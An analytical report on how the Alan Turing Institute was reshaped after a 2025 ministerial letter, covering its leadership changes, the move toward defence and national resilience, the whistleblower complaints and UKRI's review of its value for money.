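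Staff had been objecting to the leadership long before Kyle did. More than 180 signed a letter in early 2024 after the institute appointed four men to top roles, according to BusinessCloud. Kyle, the Centre for British Progress and the protesting staff all wanted new leaders, but for different purposes. When Innes resigned, one employee told Times Higher Education that this "alone won't fix the Turing", because other executives and board members had been there for years longer. Gurr said there was "no substance" to the whistleblowers' charges and that an outside investigator had upheld none of them, according to HR Grapevine (2025). He had not named the investigator, which made the finding hard for outsiders to assess.

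People also disagreed about how far a funder should set the institute's direction. DSIT told Times Higher Education that because the institute relied so heavily on public money, it was fair for the government to have "some kind of input". Johnson went further and said EPSRC "must use its funding leverage to enforce change". *How to reform a National AI Institute?* describes using the core grant as a "big stick" to push everything into defence as "asset stripping", though it admits it has no alternative plan.

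A funder can ask for more research on cyber-defence without much harm to an institute's independence, but advice on public policy is harder to reconcile with a funder's wishes. Times Higher Education reported an allegation that, after Innes resigned, Gurr and other leaders told staff that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. If the institute dropped those subjects for that reason, the government would be deciding which questions its independent adviser could ask.

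## What changed at the institute by November 2026

The institute answered Kyle on 15 August 2025, about six weeks after his letter. Innes and Gurr promised to "step up" its work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities. The Stack reported that they had set up a senior working group of government officials and institute staff, which would meet regularly and had already chosen some areas to start on. Work on health and the environment would continue where it served the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders, Times Higher Education reported.

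The BBC pointed out that the reply did not mention any change of management, which both Kyle and the protesting staff had asked for. It warned that more people would lose their jobs or not have their contracts renewed. The whistleblowers called the reply "performative" and told the BBC that nothing had changed. The institute changed a good deal over the next fifteen months, partly because of Kyle's letter.

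### New leaders

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025, less than three weeks after the reply. Times Higher Education reported that she would stay until the reorganisation finished later that year. Computer Weekly quoted her explanation that the work was concluding and "now is the right time for new leadership".

The timing of Innes's resignation suggests that pressure from Kyle played a part. She stayed after 93 staff declared a lack of confidence in the leadership at the end of 2024, but resigned two months after Kyle asked for executives with a different background. Staff had also taken their complaint to the Charity Commission only weeks before she resigned, so the effect of Kyle's letter is hard to separate from the effect of their complaint.

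Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in the cabinet reshuffle that same month. Afterwards, a spokesperson for the institute repeated its promise to step up defence work, and Times Higher Education reported that the institute was expected to keep taking direction from the government.

The board chose George Williamson as the next chief executive. He came from His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, the government unit that builds gadgets for British spy agencies (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He was due to start in May 2026, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. He closely matched the kind of executive that Kyle and the Centre for British Progress had wanted.

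Gurr's departure is weaker evidence of the letter's influence, because he had another public job to go to and the published parts of Kyle's letter had asked for new executives, not a new chair. *Doug Gurr confirmed as the new Chair of the CMA* (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 the government confirmed Gurr, then interim chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, the competition regulator, as its permanent chair for a five-year term. Research Live reported just after the Easter weekend that he had left the institute the week before, which puts his departure around the end of March or the start of April.

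The institute advertised for a new chair in the summer but does not appear to have announced one by the end of November. It also advertised for at least two new trustees, with a closing date of 11 June. This fell well short of the entirely new board that the Centre for British Progress had proposed, so some of the people whom staff blamed for the institute's problems may have stayed on after Innes and Gurr left.

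Williamson's executive team was still incomplete in the autumn. In July the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a chief scientific officer, who must be eligible for Developed Vetting, the clearance that gives regular access to top secret material. On 25 September it advertised for a chief technology officer, more than sixteen months after the last permanent one had left.

*How to reform a National AI Institute?* warned that security rules would shut out many AI experts. The vetting requirement partly supports that warning, because it reduces the pool of candidates for the institute's most senior scientific post, whose holder shapes the whole research agenda and not just the defence programme. It does not show that more junior researchers need the same clearance.

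### Fewer projects and a new security mission

In October 2025 the institute launched a new science and innovation programme. Its main addition was a mission to build tools that protect critical national infrastructure, such as energy, transport and utilities, from cyber-attacks. According to Computer Weekly, the institute also planned to work more closely with defence and security bodies in Britain and abroad on AI security, "protective sensing" and assessing strategic threats.

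The board had commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, to study how the institute could best support the government's AI ambitions in defence, national security and intelligence. His recommendations were due in November, so the institute chose its main new security mission before he reported. The recommendations do not appear to be public, so it is unclear how far they shaped what the institute did next.

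The institute also said it had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction. Computer Weekly presented this as a result of Kyle's letter. Claridge (2025) wrote in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* that the institute had cut or completed the projects to reflect Kyle's vision and secure its funding.

The dates don't support the idea that the letter caused the project closures. A cut from 104 projects to 22, which meant ending 82, was announced three months before the letter. The later total of closures was slightly lower. The two figures may count projects differently, but the letter clearly did not lead to many closures beyond those already planned. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, Vallance also traced the consultation on running fewer projects to the 2024 review.

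Kyle could still have influenced which projects survived, and he probably had more effect on what replaced them. Crawford's review, the working group with officials and the promise to strengthen defence ties at board level all followed his letter. The cyber-defence mission did too, although the institute already ran a research centre on AI for cyber-defence and might have expanded it anyway.

### What survived outside defence

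The October 2025 programme included work on health and the environment. Claridge cited current work on digital twins of hearts for the National Health Service and on a system to make weather forecasts more accurate. Gurr described the programme as a "clear step up" in defence alongside work on "pressing challenges in environment and health". Clement-Jones had feared that defence would become virtually the institute's only subject, but at that point it had not.

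But this work was less secure than Gurr had implied. At a staff meeting after Innes resigned, Gurr and other executives reportedly said that health and environment research might continue with money from outside government, and later that the institute needed to concentrate on the government's priorities. Unlike defence research, that work would then need a donor or company willing to fund it.

A year later the environment appeared to be in a stronger position than health. A job advert the Alan Turing Institute posted on 23 October 2026, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, names the institute's main research areas as the environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. It also describes a portfolio that includes environmental forecasting and "strategic capabilities", but lists neither health nor public policy.

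Other job adverts also suggest that health is no longer one of the institute's "grand challenges". Of the six vacancies shown together on one of its recruitment pages in July 2026, three were in defence and national security, two were in the environment, and one was for a chief scientific officer. None was in health. Adverts are imperfect evidence, because the institute could keep a health programme going without hiring for it, and some medical work may continue under another heading. But the government was still calling health a grand challenge in November 2025, and it would be odd to leave it out of a summary of the institute's work if it still were one.

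Public policy seems to have fared worst. The programme had already lost both its directors, and the October 2025 announcement, as Computer Weekly and Claridge reported it, did not make public policy a separate area of work. The institute still publishes policy research on security through its Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), but that does not replace the general advice on AI ethics and regulation that Clement-Jones wanted to protect.

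### From defence to "national resilience"

Williamson described the institute's purpose more broadly than Kyle had. He told the *Guardian* in October 2026 that its main focus would be "national resilience", which ranged from protecting critical systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states, according to Stan. The term covers much civilian work. Better weather forecasts, for example, help a country cope with floods, which may be one reason environmental research lasted better than health research. Work to keep hospital systems running during a cyber-attack would also count, but a digital twin of a patient's heart would be harder to justify.

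Williamson also argued that Britain should have AI it controls, because political or commercial pressure could leave it without the best foreign models when it needed them. The US government had blocked foreign access to the American company Anthropic's best models for a time in June 2026. "We shouldn't depend solely on systems we can't inspect or control," he said, and he wanted the country to have some AI that it could use without anyone's permission. He accepted that the institute could not match the budgets of the big AI companies, but it could build smaller, nationally owned models for start-ups.

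According to the advert for a distinguished scientist, the successful candidate will lead a team that trains medium-sized language models, adapts existing ones and makes them run on limited hardware, sometimes in classified settings. The team will also evaluate models and study how they work internally.

In 2023 Blair and Hague criticised the institute for missing language models altogether. By 2026 the institute wanted to make them a national mission, citing sovereign capability. This answers part of their criticism, though late. The salary of £96,000 to £115,000 may make it hard to recruit someone with an international reputation and practical experience of training models, if critics are right about how much more companies pay.

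Williamson's remedy also only partly answers his argument, because if a foreign government cut off the strongest models, a small British one would keep some services running but would not match them. The advert mentions distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. If the larger model is foreign, Britain would still depend on it during training, although no one could switch off the finished British model. Williamson's proposal is therefore better suited to a few essential or secret uses than to replacing American AI across the economy.

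CETaS published its own roadmap on sovereignty in November 2026. This is slight evidence against the prediction that a defence-focused institute would do work nobody outside could see, though secret projects could be growing at the same time and outsiders could not easily tell.

### The complaints about management

Anonymous employees sent a complaint to the Charity Commission in August 2025. Its eight concerns went well beyond the dispute over defence. The employees accused the institute's leaders of misusing public money, creating a toxic working environment and failing to deliver the charity's mission, according to Claridge. They said the trustees had not given the institute direction or held its leaders to account, The Stack reported. They also described a culture of "retaliation" and "defensiveness" and warned that the institute might collapse.

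Some of these concerns dated back to at least December 2024, when staff raised the institute's financial transparency, duty of care and protection of whistleblowers, according to a parliamentary question recorded on Parallel Parliament. Vallance replied that UKRI had not investigated the anonymous complaint it received. UKRI had passed the complaint to the institute's own whistleblowing team, and later received the response to an independent review of it.

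Staff had complained to UKRI, the institute's main funder, about how the institute was run, and UKRI sent the complaint back to the institute. This was consistent with the institute's status as an independent charity, but it helps explain why employees turned to the regulator eight months later.

Innes and Gurr said in August that they had not seen the new complaint and were committed to "honesty, integrity and transparency". By October Gurr was rejecting the allegations outright on the basis of the unnamed investigator's findings.

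The Charity Commission confirmed in August that it was assessing the complaint, according to Charity Times' *CEO at governance row hit charity steps down*. It then handled the complaint as a compliance case, which examines whether trustees are meeting their duties. In March 2026 it closed the case with formal guidance and did not open a statutory inquiry, a more serious investigation that gives the regulator stronger powers.

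The commission's formal guidance vindicated neither side. The commission would probably have gone further if it had found strong evidence of misused money, so the most serious accusation remains unproven. But the guidance is hard to reconcile with Gurr's statement that the charges had no substance. Because the commission was examining the trustees' duties, the outcome also provides little evidence about whether managers had bullied or punished individual employees.

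UKRI's midterm review, published a few weeks later, supported some of the milder complaints. It called for stronger governance and more open decisions about priorities, and found that value for money was "not yet satisfactory", though this is a different charge from misuse of funds. The review also praised the institute's people and found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", which counts against the claim that it was failing in its mission altogether.

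### The midterm review and the money

The review, which UKRI published on 2 April 2026, concluded that the institute had strong foundations but needed to state its purpose clearly and deliver more. Its "overall strategic alignment", meaning how well its work matched national needs, was also not yet satisfactory. The panel made five recommendations:

- a "clear, single purpose mission" with national resilience, security and defence at its core;
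- stronger governance and a more transparent way of setting priorities;
- the return of outside scientific advice and scrutiny;
- closer engagement with the institute's main stakeholders, including seats on the board;
- a framework for measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

The 2024 review had not put defence ahead of health or the environment. Two years later, a second independent panel's first recommendation was a single mission built around security. The institute had by then promised to step up its defence work and launched a programme to do so, but the panel evidently thought this was not enough.

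The change gave Kyle's demand backing it had lacked in July 2025, when it was only one minister's view. But the panel may not have reached its conclusion independently of him. UKRI commissioned the review while it was working with the government to carry out Kyle's vision, as Vallance had told Parliament in an answer on Parallel Parliament. UKRI's published summary is consistent with the panel having agreed with Kyle on the merits, or having taken the government's priorities as its definition of national need.

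The other four recommendations owe less to Kyle, because they address problems that the 2024 panel and the institute's staff had described before he intervened. UKRI wrote of "reinstating" scientific advice, which implies that the institute had once had outside advisers and lost them. The advert for a chief scientific officer made convening a Scientific Advisory Board part of the job, so the institute had begun to act on this point by July.

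UKRI said it would help Williamson prepare a plan and a set of "critical success factors" by September 2026, and that an independent assessment would follow. Charlotte Deane, the UKRI official responsible for AI, said the organisation was "prepared to make difficult changes" where the national interest required them, but she did not say that these would include cutting the grant.

On 30 November the institute learned that a review had found "positive progress" on value for money and judged it to be on the right trajectory, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026). The article calls this a midterm review, but it is probably the follow-up assessment that UKRI had promised in April, since the April findings were much less favourable. "Progress" is a more modest verdict than "satisfactory", the standard the institute had failed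 to meet in the spring. Williamson had been in charge for about six months, long enough to produce a credible plan but not to show many research results from it.

By November 2026, nothing made public indicated that UKRI had withheld any of the £100 million core grant, or that the government had decided what would follow when the grant ends in 2029. Staff had feared losing the money, but the institute appears to have kept it while moving in the direction Kyle wanted. The threat may have worked, or the government may never have meant to take back money it had already promised.

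Progress on Kyle's demand for "reduced dependency" on government funding is harder to judge because the demand applied from the 2026-27 financial year, which ends in March 2027. Different ministers will decide on later funding, now that DSIT no longer exists.
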